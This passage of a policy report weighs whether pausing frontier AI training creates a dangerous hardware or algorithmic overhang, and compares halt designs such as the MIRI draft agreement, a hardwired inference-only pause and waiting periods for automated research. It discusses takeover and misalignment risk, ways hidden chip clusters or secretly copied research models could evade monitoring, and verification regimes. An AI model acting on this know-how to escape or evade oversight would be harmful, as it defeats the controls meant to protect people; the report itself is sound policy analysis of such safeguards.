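This was more clearly true when AI was a small part of the chip market. Before ChatGPT, according to Newman, factories made close to 100 million graphics processors a year, mostly for video games. In 2026, the chip industry depends heavily on AI, and a halt that shut down AI services would hurt it badly. A cap on training would not, because demand for inference would keep funding better chips while training runs stopped growing, just as demand for aircraft funded better jet engines. The objection is therefore strongest for a cap on run size, the kind of halt most likely to create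 a hardware overhang.

Newman describes the AI boom itself as the use of an overhang, in a looser sense of the word. Chip factories, digital text and computerised office work had all developed for other reasons, and AI companies could draw on them once language models became useful. The boom shows that existing resources can support several years of very fast growth, but not what would happen after a pause, because nothing had held AI below an earlier trend and most of the chips still had to be made.

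### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In late September, it said it would pause other training of its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. By 7 October, that pause could have lasted little more than two weeks.

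These pauses were far too short to show which of Stein-Perlman's models is right. At the growth rates in the two-year example, effective compute rises about 11 per cent in two weeks, while a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes an increase of about 15 per cent. If OpenAI caught up completely, its next model would therefore score less than a point higher than if it merely resumed its old pace, and ordinary differences between successive models would hide the effect.

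The pauses also affected only OpenAI. Its competitors kept training, other companies kept buying chips, and OpenAI could learn from what its competitors released. After an industry-wide pause, developers would have no newer frontier models to learn from.

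## Could an overhang make a pause worse than no pause?

A pause that ends in a jump could still do more good than harm, because it also delays dangerous AI and gives people time to prepare. To show that the world would be safer without the pause, a critic has to defend four claims:

1. The pause builds an overhang.
2. Developers use the overhang quickly once the pause ends.
3. Rapid progress is more dangerous than steady progress.
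4. The added danger outweighs the benefit of the extra time.

Someone who accepts only the first three can conclude that an overhang makes a pause less useful, but not that it makes a pause harmful. Not every way of slowing AI builds an overhang. Stein-Perlman, writing for AI Impacts, says that policies that make compute more expensive or slow the spread of ideas do not.

### Why critics expect a pause to backfire

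The participants in the 2023 debate that Scott Alexander summarised on Astral Codex Ten all thought AI was dangerous, but the organisers found nobody to defend the simple six-month pause that thousands of people had demanded in an open letter. Alexander writes that most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway. The pause might therefore delay nothing, and if it did delay training, better hardware would let developers make up the lost progress in one jump.

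That jump would be small after a six-month pause. At the growth rates in the two-year example, training compute grows about 2.2-fold in six months, so a six-month cap on run size would hold back roughly that much growth. The objection matters more for pauses that last years.

Nora Belrose argues against longer pauses in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). Belrose expects progress to be gradual by default, because each increase in compute brings a smaller improvement. Developers can then use well-tested systems to help check and correct the next, slightly stronger one. After a sudden jump, the new system might be much smarter than its developers and all their trusted AI systems together, and they would have little time to notice and fix a fault. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, comes from such jumps.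 On this view, even a long delay is not worth a higher chance of a jump.

Belrose also expects governments to leave hardware research out of a pause, since chips have so many other uses. If computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, it rises 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. By itself, this is a modest overhang. Effective compute grows 15× a year in the two-year example, so a decade of cheaper chips would equal about one year of normal progress. The overhang becomes large only if companies also keep buying more chips, which strong demand for inference would encourage.

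Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used a related argument to defend building advanced AI soon. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), he argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as AI systems generally smarter than humans, would give people time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write regulations. In a passage quoted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, he added that AGI is safest if it arrives soon and then improves slowly, partly because an early arrival would leave "less of a compute overhang".

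This is an argument against any delay, not only against pauses. If AGI arrives later, chips will be cheaper and more plentiful when it does, as Shulman and Sandberg had warned. But Altman also wrote that leading developers might at some point agree to limit how fast their training compute grows, and that they would probably need to slow down together at critical moments.

Some readers in the LessWrong discussion found the claim about overhang confusing. One objected that if AGI arrived very soon, developers would still be spending far less on compute than they could, so they could scale up quickly. Another took Altman to mean that after a ten-year delay, AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. Both points can be true, because an early arrival leaves fewer chips in the world but more room to increase spending on them. An early arrival therefore doesn't clearly reduce the overhang.

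### Less time near the danger

*Slower tech development can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* distinguishes two benefits of slowing a technology down. Later arrival gives people more time to reduce risks beforehand, while gradual arrival gives them more time to respond as they see the technology develop. A pause followed by a jump in AI capabilities gives people more time to prepare but less time to respond.

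The two-year example can show how large each is. Suppose effective compute is 1 today and grows 15× a year, and the critical range runs from 15× to 1,500× today's level. Models in this range are advanced enough to teach researchers about the dangerous systems to come but not yet beyond human control. The range's boundaries are invented for illustration.

| What happens | Progress enters the range | Progress leaves the range | Time inside |
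|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | Year 1.0 | Year 2.7 | 1.7 years |
| Complete two-year pause, instant catch-up | Year 2.0 | Year 2.7 | 0.7 years |
| Complete two-year pause, then the old rate | Year 3.0 | Year 4.7 | 1.7 years |
| Two-year cap on run size, then a fivefold jump and the old rate | Year 2.0 | Year 3.3 | 1.3 years |

A complete pause here means the best models don't improve at all for two years. Instant catch-up requires that chips and methods accumulate as fast as they would have without the pause, and that developers can use all of them on the day it ends. Effective compute then jumps from 1 to 225, so developers skip the first part of the range. The third row assumes developers gain nothing from the pause and continue from where they stopped.

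The fourth row is more realistic. Efficiency still improves 3× a year under the cap, so effective compute reaches 9 by the end. Developers then enlarge their training runs fivefold, which raises effective compute to 45, and it grows at the old rate from there. The jump is shown as immediate for simplicity, though the larger runs would take months.

If catch-up is instant, progress leaves the range at year 2.7, the same as without a pause. The pause therefore adds no time overall, but replaces a year inside the range with a year before it. If safety researchers achieve more in a year with the stronger models, the pause reduces what they achieve. Stein-Perlman considers time more valuable near the end, when models are more powerful and people better understand what the dangerous ones will look like.

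With the fivefold jump, researchers gain a year before the range and lose about 0.4 years inside it, so the pause reduces what they achieve only if a month inside the range is worth more than about 2.5 months before it. If progress resumes at the old rate, they gain two years and lose nothing. An overhang therefore shortens the critical period only if developers use it faster than they would otherwise have crossed the range. If developers need 1.7 years or more to put the stored chips and methods to use, researchers lose no time inside the range.

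The start date also matters. Alexander describes a "surgical pause", which would begin just before AI becomes dangerous, so that researchers have advanced models to study. Suppose a one-year pause begins at year 1.0, when models have just reached the critical range. Even with instant catch-up, models remain in the range for 1.7 years. Researchers spend the first of those years with models at the lower edge, then see a jump to 225. They lose the chance to study the models in between, but the total time in the range is no shorter. Timing such a pause is difficult because nobody knows where the range begins.

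### Is rapid progress more dangerous?

In the table, time in the critical range counts as time to learn. That time could also add risk, because dangerous models may already be in use. If so, crossing the range faster would reduce the risk.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model of slowing AI development to work out when a pause followed by faster progress adds danger. Danger is measured as hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe if none has happened yet. State hazard comes from having an AI model of a given capability in the world, so it builds up over time. Step hazard comes from training a stronger AI model with unknown properties, so it builds up with each gain in capability.

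Gan considers a period that begins when AI can automate software engineering and ends when it surpasses top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Without a pause, this takes 18 months. Compute keeps growing during a pause, so developers resume with more of it and pass through each later level faster. If safety research teaches nothing in the meantime, the change in total hazard is

change = δ × h − hazard saved by passing later levels faster

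δ is the length of the pause, and h is the monthly state hazard of the model in use when it begins. For a twelve-month pause at the start, the first term is 0.028 and the second 0.201. Total hazard falls by 0.173, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 70 per cent. By the same formulas, development after the pause takes about 11 months instead of 18.

So in this case the overhang makes the pause safer. But a pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because it leaves a more dangerous model in use during the pause. This counts against a surgical pause, unless safety research progresses enough in that time to compensate.

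The result depends on each gain in capability carrying the same step hazard however fast it happens. Gan acknowledges that if hazard rose more than proportionally with speed, catching up could add risk. Suppose the step hazard of each gain doubled when developers made that gain twice as fast. After the twelve-month pause, developers pass every later level at least 1.35 times as fast as they would have without one. Step hazard makes up half of the original total hazard of 1.39, so it would rise by at least 0.24, more than the 0.173 that the pause saved.

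Belrose's concern about having too little time to find and fix faults is a reason to expect this stronger effect of speed, but nobody has measured that effect. Gan's starting figure of 75 per cent is also a judgement taken from the AI Futures Project, not an estimate from data. In the model, a small change in how speed affects danger can change whether a pause helps or harms.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that progress would be gradual even without a pause. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that intelligence probably has thresholds. An AI system that needs a large part of the world's computing power might discover much better algorithms and chip designs. Soon afterwards, there could be a thousand systems smarter than people and thinking thousands of times faster.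 They see a lot of room for greater efficiency because a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. Developers could also use the chips that trained a system to run many copies of it.

If they are right, avoiding a pause would not guarantee the steady progress that Altman and Belrose want to preserve. But a threshold could also make an overhang more dangerous, because a system that discovers better algorithms can do more with them, and sooner, if many chips are already available.

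### Weighing the jump against the delay

A pause delays AI progress, and it can also lead to a sudden jump in capabilities, depending on how it ends. The harm from the jump could outweigh the benefit of the delay, but showing that it does takes a specific argument. Belrose argues that almost all of the danger comes from sudden jumps. A critic who thinks gradual progress is also very dangerous needs a different argument, because a pause delays that danger too.

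The direct benefit is largest if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived during the pause. In the table, progress enters the critical range at year 1.0 without a pause and no earlier than year 2.0 with one, even if developers catch up instantly. If dangerous AI were decades away, a two-year pause would gain little, and an overhang could more easily outweigh that gain.

Developers are also unlikely to catch up instantly after a broad halt. Investment and recruitment would have suffered, and some of the missed work has to be done in sequence. This reply is weaker for a pause that covers only the largest training runs, because most research and chip production could continue and most of the hardware overhang would remain.

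Yudkowsky and Soares also question whether earlier access to stronger models would make up for having less time. They think nobody is close to knowing how to make AI systems reliably care about what their designers want, and that training more systems sooner would not solve this. They cite earlier writing by Soares on why this research takes serial effort, meaning steps that must be done one after another.

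*A note about differential technological development* illustrates the point with an invented project of 1,000 person-years. Researchers can do 900 in parallel, in pieces of five years each. The other 100 are four 25-year pieces that can't be divided, so the project takes at least 25 years however many people join. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years leaves the work unfinished.

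On this view, years of delay are valuable even if the best models don't improve during them. But the illustration doesn't show that real safety research is like this, or that 25 years is the right figure. A two-year pause would not be enough to finish the indivisible part if it took 40 years, and might not be necessary if it took two.

A commenter on the note put more weight on the length of the final stage, between understanding roughly how to build AGI and reaching strong superintelligence. The commenter guessed that each doubling of this stage could be worth 0.5 to 1 per cent of the future's value, and that it would help to keep the systems in use close to the best that is technically possible. A pause widens that gap. If the critical range in the table stands for this final stage, instant catch-up shortens it from 1.7 years to 0.7, which would lose about 0.6 to 1.3 per cent of the future's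 value on the commenter's guess. Whether the pause is still worthwhile depends on what people do with the extra year before the critical range.

Some people doubt that overhang was Altman's real reason for moving fast because of his later conduct. Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* contrasts his argument with his plans to expand chip production. Its author added in a later LessWrong comment that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares say these efforts showed that his argument was a "hollow" excuse for racing ahead.

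That is a criticism of Altman, and the argument could be sound whatever his motives. But someone who fears that AGI will arrive in a world full of chips has a clear reason to slow chip production rather than speed it up. A larger stock of chips would also increase the overhang if a government later imposed a pause.

### Does safety research need the newest models?

A pause does little for safety research if researchers need stronger models to make progress. Belrose argues that a pause would limit them to models no more powerful than GPT-4, which developers could already align fairly well. Altman wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

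Belrose treats the years before GPT-3's release in 2020 as a historical test. Safety researchers had no general-purpose AI system to study, so they worked on theory, philosophical arguments and small experiments. Belrose argues that this work produced little of use and some misleading ideas. Later methods, such as training a model on human ratings of its answers, turned hard-to-control language models into helpful assistants.

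This history suggests that researchers benefit from having capable models to study, but it does not show that they need a new one every year. Before 2020, they had nothing like a modern language model, whereas in a pause they would keep every existing model. A commenter on Belrose's essay noted that several people had already disputed the claim that alignment research needs larger models. Researchers may also have years of work left on existing models, such as working out how they produce their answers.

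The premise has weakened since 2023 in one respect. A pause that began in late 2026 would leave researchers with models far beyond GPT-4, including systems that can do part of the research themselves. According to Gan, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argues that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. His argument supports the idea that better models help, but it also implies that a year of pause would be more valuable now than in 2023. Existing models also still pose unsolved problems. OpenAI stopped some of its training in 2026 until it had better safeguards.

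Experiments on existing models also can't answer every question about much stronger ones. In an interview summarised by Tom Reed, his guest argued that experiments on frontier models only approximate superintelligence from below. He saw theory as a complement to these experiments and thought alignment researchers at AI companies were producing diminishing returns. Theoretical work could continue during a pause, but the record before 2020 gives some reason to doubt it would achieve much alone.

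How fast safety research progresses also determines how long it makes sense to wait. Nick Bostrom estimates the best length of wait in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), counting only the interests of people alive today. Waiting makes launching superintelligence less risky, but some people die in the meantime who might have lived much longer with its help. The table gives his results for an initial 20 per cent risk of catastrophe.

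| Yearly reduction in risk from safety work | Best time to wait |
|---|---|
| 0% or 1% | None |
| 10% | 8 months |
| 50% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years |

A long wait makes sense only if safety work makes real progress, but if that work reduces the risk very quickly, the wait can be shorter. The best waiting times would be different if Bostrom also counted future generations. He concludes that under many assumptions, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. Such a pause would let safety researchers work with the most advanced model available, but developers would have to stop when they were most tempted to continue. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

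The effect of a pause also depends on how developers use their chips during it. One version of a pause in Gan's model moves compute from improving AI to safety research. Under ten sets of assumptions about how well such research works, this lowers the probability of catastrophe by 21 to 68 percentage points. The early pause in which researchers learned nothing lowered it by less than 5 points. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that what people learn during a pause could matter more than the speed of the catch-up.

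An overhang could therefore make a pause worse than no pause, but only under an unusual combination of conditions. Developers would have to make up most of the lost progress within months of the pause ending, the speed of that catch-up would itself have to be dangerous, and researchers would have to learn little during the pause. The argument is most convincing for a pause that starts well before the critical range, lets chips accumulate and ends all at once.

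### Lifting a pause gradually

A government could keep the overhang from causing a jump by raising the limit in steps. If it allowed effective compute to grow by no more than 15× a year after the complete two-year pause, progress would cross the critical range between years 3.0 and 4.7 (the table's third row), even if developers had enough chips to go much faster. Within that limit, if efficiency improved 3× a year, the government could let training compute grow about 5× a year. Stein-Perlman likewise suggests a gradually rising ceiling rather than one that expires.

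Belrose replies that this would only partly solve the problem, because the hardware that developers may legally use would still grow faster than it would have without a pause. That is true if the government wants developers to return to the old trend, but the return can be slow. If effective compute grew 30× a year after the pause instead of 15×, progress through the critical range would still take about 1.4 years, compared with 1.7 without a pause. Developers would need almost eight years to rejoin the old trend.

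The more serious objection is political. Belrose doubts that governments would follow a carefully designed schedule, and expects arguments about when to lift the pause to become a culture war. Belrose's commenter agreed that removing all limits after a temporary stop would make a fast takeoff more likely, so they disagree partly about whether governments would remove all limits. A government that expects a dangerous jump might also make the opposite mistake and keep extending the pause, which would let the overhang grow.

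A growing overhang can also make an abrupt end to a pause more likely. Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), models a pause agreed by two rival countries, one six months behind the other. Each has to be able to respond in time if the other secretly resumes development. At the start, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up with its paused rival. Two years later it would need only 5.7 months, because compute doubles every six months during the pause.

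The less time countries have to respond to cheating, the more monitoring they need to deter it. In Gan's example, after about 19 months that monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth to at least one of the countries. Halving the cost would extend this to about 32 months, while doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start. These times depend on assumed values. Even so, the unused chips that would make a jump possible also give each country a stronger reason to break the agreement before anyone can lift it gradually.

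## Which designs of a halt deal with efficiency gains and overhang?

A compute cap alone leaves both problems in place, because researchers keep improving their methods and companies can keep buying chips. Several groups have therefore drafted plans that also restrict research, chip production or the use of AI systems as researchers. Few of these plans deal equally well with both problems, and some that firmly limit capability would leave a lot of hardware available when they ended.

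### A training cap with a ban on research

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), restricts research more than the other designs do. As described earlier, it would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22, and allow no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce these limits. Inspectors would at first have constant physical access to the monitored chips, to check that they were running existing models rather than training new ones. The coalition would look for existing chips through sales records, power use and intelligence work, and would track new ones from the factory. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the coalition could impose sanctions and, if those failed, disrupt the project.

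The drafters think the cap would fail without restrictions on research, because steady efficiency gains would eventually make even consumer computers dangerous. Progress can also be sudden. The draft cites an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of normal progress. A jump of that size would come with little warning for regulators and reduce a cap's margin from a factor of 10 to 1.4, which efficiency gains of 3× a year would use up in less than four months. The drafters also worry about approaches other than deep learning, which might need far less compute.

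The ban would cover capabilities research and work that undermines monitoring, such as improvements to distributed training. It would exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett explains why such a regime might come too late. He lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, new ways of building AI, the creation of a dangerous model, the release of a dangerous model, and the release of a model that can survive without human help. He rates a failure of research restrictions as only difficult to reverse, but such a failure could directly cause more algorithmic progress, which is almost impossible to reverse.

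Barnett recommends that governments start tracking chips, keep chipmaking concentrated, develop monitoring technology, watch AI capabilities and talk to rival states. These steps would make a later halt easier to enforce. But none would slow algorithmic progress, so any given cap would still provide less safety margin the longer governments spent preparing.

The MIRI draft does less to limit overhang. It lets factories keep making chips and people keep using them for inference, so the stock of chips could grow throughout a halt that might last decades. Scher and colleagues recognise that a country with many chips could break the agreement and advance quickly. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would lose the use of existing AI. The drafters chose the more permissive version as a compromise.

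They would lift the restrictions only under conditions such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a cautious, globally monitored project to develop AI. Such a project could bring the stored hardware into use slowly. If the agreement collapsed, each country could use its hardware at once.

A regulator could also respond to better methods by lowering the cap, without restricting research. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could do this. If the agency started at 10^24 FLOP and lowered the cap threefold a year, it would reach 10^22 FLOP after a little over four years. At 30 per cent of their rated speed, 16 H100s could complete a run of that size in 24 days, so the agency would also have to reduce the maximum size of cluster that can go unmonitored. Each cut to the cap would also add to the overhang.

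### Could governments enforce a ban on research?

About half of the innovations in Barnett's 2025 study needed no more than eight H100s. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) examines 28 ways of checking whether people are obeying a research ban, but he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s.

One of the most useful designs would act after a new method is discovered, when researchers need a big cluster to test and use it. Inspectors would review the code of every training run on monitored chips and could reject any run that used an unfamiliar method. A secret group could then apply its discoveries only on its own hidden hardware. This check would be most effective against scale-dependent gains, because they are largest in the large runs that inspectors can see.

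Scher would rely mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, and asylum for the informant's family. It could also let countries demand an inspection of any site at short notice, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, though no country has ever used that right. Known AI companies would be easier to watch. Automated tools could review their code, and auditors could work inside them permanently, as inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

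A ban could be useful without catching everyone. Scher guesses that prison sentences, stigma and the loss of investment would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. In the earlier illustration of a compute freeze, efficiency rose 12-fold in ten years. If a tenfold cut in research effort made progress ten times slower, efficiency would rise only about 2.1-fold. If progress slowed only 2.5-fold, as the AI Futures Model projects for a tenfold cut in experiment compute, efficiency would rise about 5.4-fold.

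AI systems that can do research make a ban much harder to enforce. People can easily copy such a system, run it on a few chips and keep it secret, since it has no colleagues to report it. Once AI can do the research alone, a secret project needs only compute, and rules aimed at human experts become much less effective. Scher suggests preventing developers from building such systems, for example by limiting computer code to 5 per cent of training data. By late 2026 it was already partly too late for that, given how much research AI companies had handed to their models. Governments could instead require chips to run only approved models, but similar technology has a poor record of stopping people from copying films and music. Controls on AI systems that do research would at least raise fewer legal and moral objections than controls on people.

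A government that won't let inspectors into its military data centres may also hide a research programme, and an honest government would struggle to prove it has none. The agreement itself would also require secrecy, because published methods would help anyone trying to evade it. Scher discusses reviewing papers before publication and classifying some ideas from the moment they exist, as US law does for nuclear weapons design. But many valuable methods in AI are short enough to explain in a conversation, and public research may be only several months behind the companies' own.

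The most serious objection is the harm to scientific freedom. Scher warns that bad actors could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that well-meaning officials could stop harmless work with badly written rules. Interviews, monitoring software on work computers and advance approval of projects would affect thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence poses a greater authoritarian risk, since it could give one to ten people control of the most powerful technology in history. This answer will persuade only those who think superintelligence is close and someone might control it.

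How much of this a government needs depends on the cap's margin. With a large margin, the government could start by checking the methods used on monitored chips and leave most researchers alone, but with a small one it might need a research ban from the start. Scher is unsure how easy verification would be.

### Replacing the chips that can train new models

Another approach would remove the hardware used to train frontier models. More than two dozen researchers set out this "hardwired pause" in a working paper in October 2026. Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, summarised it in Mint, an Indian newspaper. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips. Governments would monitor existing chips and retire them once there were enough replacements. Some training-capable chips could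 remain in internationally governed centres for declared research.

Holliday explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, an interview with him and Fithian, that training requires certain operations that an inference-only chip would restrict. Designers could go further and build one approved model into the chip itself. The company Taalas already sells such chips. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports that they produce about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, roughly ten times as many as an ordinary AI chip. They are risky to buy while better models keep appearing, but a pause would remove that drawback.

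The Berkeley researchers say that the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. Anyone breaking the pause would need a hidden fleet of chips, and more efficient training reduces the number of chips needed. According to Fithian, OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its leading model in autumn 2026. Training something significantly better would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, which would be hard to disguise as ordinary inference.

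Suppose Astra took 100,000 chips five months to train, and a dangerous model would need ten times as much compute. Training that model in a year would take about 417,000 chips. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, says the working paper's analysis suggests that governments could locate more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips. If there were ten million chips, up to 10,000 could be missing. Someone who had all 10,000 would need a 42-fold improvement in efficiency to train the dangerous model in a year. With only 1,000 chips, they would need a 417-fold improvement.

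| Yearly efficiency gain | Years until 10,000 hidden chips are enough | Years until 1,000 hidden chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 8.3 | 13.4 |
| 1.78× | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| 3× | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| 10× | 1.6 | 2.6 |

The example is invented, but it shows why the pace of efficiency gains matters. The pause would keep such a model out of reach for ten years only if efficiency improved by no more than about 1.8× a year with 1,000 chips missing, or 1.45× with 10,000 missing. These rates are at or below the low end of the credible range of 1.5× to 10× a year.

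However, the hardwired pause would itself lower the rate, because researchers couldn't efficiently test new methods on inference-only chips. A compute freeze lets them keep their existing hardware, whereas this plan would gradually take it away. The slower rates are therefore more plausible under this plan than under a cap. The pause would also weaken the loop in which AI systems improve their successors, because the systems could propose new methods but would have few chips to test them on.

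Some efficiency gains would continue. A hidden cluster of eight H100s might be enough to develop a useful method, and existing models could generate better training data on inference-only chips. Research at the permitted centres might also help evaders if its results became public.

This design would leave less of a hardware overhang than the others. Companies would own few training-capable chips when the pause ended, and would have to wait for new ones. Chips with a model built into them could not run its successor, so there would not be millions of machines ready to run copies of a newly trained system. But the factories would have stayed open to make inference-only chips, so they could probably return to making training-capable chips faster than an industry that had shut down. Their manufacturing methods might also have improved during the pause.

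Controlling new chip production looks like the easier part. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and concludes that nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips. It suggests halting production of new chips if other controls fail.

The plan's main weakness is the period before the old chips are gone. Governments would have to find nearly all of them and verify that nobody was using them for training. Fithian says the tools for this are still in development. The Berkeley researchers also warn that governments may lack the patience to keep cooperating, and that companies with approved models could become protected monopolies. Fithian and Holliday assume that the United States and China both want the pause, provided each can check on the other.

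### Pausing when AI reaches expert level

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, the pause comes much later than in MIRI's draft. As Gan describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race towards superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its compute and makes its research transparent, inspectors count chips, and all training takes place in audited clusters.

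Transparency would help both governments anticipate efficiency gains and adjust their limits, though it would not stop the gains. It would also make it harder for either country to build a secret lead in methods. But it might let someone with a hidden cluster learn the same methods.

By 2035, AI systems could presumably do most AI research. MIRI's proposal calls for a halt before then, because governments would otherwise have to control the use of models as well as their training. But a later halt would give safety researchers far more capable systems to work with.

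Overhang is the bigger difficulty for Plan A because compute keeps growing during the pause. At the growth rate in Gan's earlier example, compute would increase about 1,000-fold in five years. The agreement in that example stopped being worthwhile after about 19 months, or 32 with cheaper monitoring, whereas Plan A's pause is meant to last 60. Chip production may grow more slowly in the 2030s, which would keep the agreement worthwhile for longer. The two countries could also limit chip production themselves, and a five-year pause would probably require this unless monitoring became very cheap.

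### Slowing down automated research

Some proposals would slow the research that AI systems do without restricting training runs. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, sets out the Institute for Progress's version, in which governments would first define thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company passed one, incentives would encourage it to move resources away from the riskiest research, which it could then use to make automation safer or to help people benefit from existing AI.

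The plan addresses the most worrying source of efficiency gains, the feedback loop that could compress years of progress into months. Efficiency gains from ordinary research would continue. Because the plan does not aim to limit large training runs, it need not create the kind of overhang that a cap does. But if the incentives disappeared, a company that had moved chips to other work could move them back within days and then run more AI researchers than before.

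The thresholds are the weak point. Barnett writes that nobody knows how to measure whether a system is capable enough to drive the development of dangerous AI without human help. Anthropic's figure for the share of research that Claude leads would not settle this, for the reasons given earlier. Companies would also be giving up the work from which they stand to gain the largest advantage. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, so their 23 recommendations focus on preparation, such as better government oversight and verification technology.

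A waiting period would avoid the need to measure how far automation has gone. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic adopted one in November 2026. The company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days.

The length of the wait matters a great deal if progress accelerates. In the earlier example of a self-sustaining loop, efficiency doubled nine times in 17 months, and the last doubling took about two weeks. If every doubling required a new model, a 14-day wait would stretch the 17 months to about 21, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would stretch them to between 35 and 44. A fixed wait therefore slows the loop most when it is running fastest. These figures are upper estimates, because the older models would continue their research during each wait. The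 rule would also not slow efficiency gains that people discover.

### If only the United States stops

Chinese AI developers learn so much from American ones that a halt might slow them too, according to an analysis published in December 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. It estimates that Chinese AI is 6 to 7 months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without American work to follow. Critics of a halt often assume instead that China would carry on at the same speed and take the lead.

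The smaller figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, counting from public release. ChinaTalk would add two months, because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. That would raise the two estimates to about 9 months and 15 to 16 months.

For the larger figure, ChinaTalk relies on work by the Institute for Progress. The leading American developers have access to about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, based on how capability has grown with compute in the past. This is close to the two-year example in this report, where effective compute takes about 12 months to grow 16-fold. The institute then estimated from limited evidence, including DeepSeek's experiments with distillation, that distillation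 shortens the lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk adds those 6.5 months to the observed gap of seven months.

The estimate assumes that Chinese developers are no better than American ones at turning compute into capability. ChinaTalk argues that DeepSeek's efficient training doesn't contradict this, because American companies can run more experiments and can copy Chinese methods too. The estimate may also be too low, because besides distillation, Chinese developers can buy training data and practice tasks months later at a much lower price, read about new techniques, or steal secrets. If American companies block distillation, part of the Chinese advantage will disappear whether or not there is a halt. Anthropic says that its early measures cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects distillers to find ways around the measures.

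A complete American halt would gain less than 13 or 14 months, because Chinese developers could still learn from the models already released. They might match those models in six or seven months. Scher and colleagues likewise expect the nearest Chinese company to catch up about six months after a halt by the United States alone. Chinese progress would probably slow after that, because developers would have no leader to follow. It would still continue as they added chips and improved their methods.

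ChinaTalk mainly considers slowdowns, for which its argument is stronger. If American companies gave up half their compute, their 16-fold advantage would fall to eightfold. By the same reasoning, their lead from compute would shrink from 13 months to about 10. If they instead delayed each release by six months, Chinese developers would also have to wait six months longer for new models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate AI on its own and keep its lead. That seems plausible for a moderate slowdown, but an indefinite halt by one side would eventually erase any lead.

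Overhang has an advantage for a country that halts alone. American companies, for example, would still own their chips and could resume quickly if a Chinese rival came close. But resuming that way would probably end the halt suddenly, with both countries racing, and such an ending makes an overhang most dangerous. Gan also warns that one country's rules for slowing AI can increase the risk for the whole world.

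### The designs compared

| Design | Efficiency gains | Overhang | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | Bans research that makes general-purpose AI more capable and rejects unapproved methods on monitored chips | Chips accumulate in monitored centres; safety conditions govern the restart | Small secret projects could escape notice, and enforcement intrudes on researchers |
| Cap that an agency lowers | Offsets gains in declared training runs | Grows with every cut | Small unmonitored clusters become powerful enough within years |
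| Hardwired pause | Slows research by removing the chips used for experiments | Small in hardware, though factories could switch back | Governments must find and retire the old chips, and a full decade requires slow efficiency gains |
| Plan A | Makes new methods visible to both countries | Large, because compute keeps growing for five years | Expert-level AI already exists, and cheating gets faster each year |
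| Institute for Progress proposal | Slows the riskiest automated research and leaves other research alone | Little from the plan itself, but companies could quickly move chips back | Nobody has a reliable way to measure the thresholds |
| Waiting period for new models | Slows the loop in which AI improves AI | Little, because training continues between waits | Human research and older models continue during each wait |
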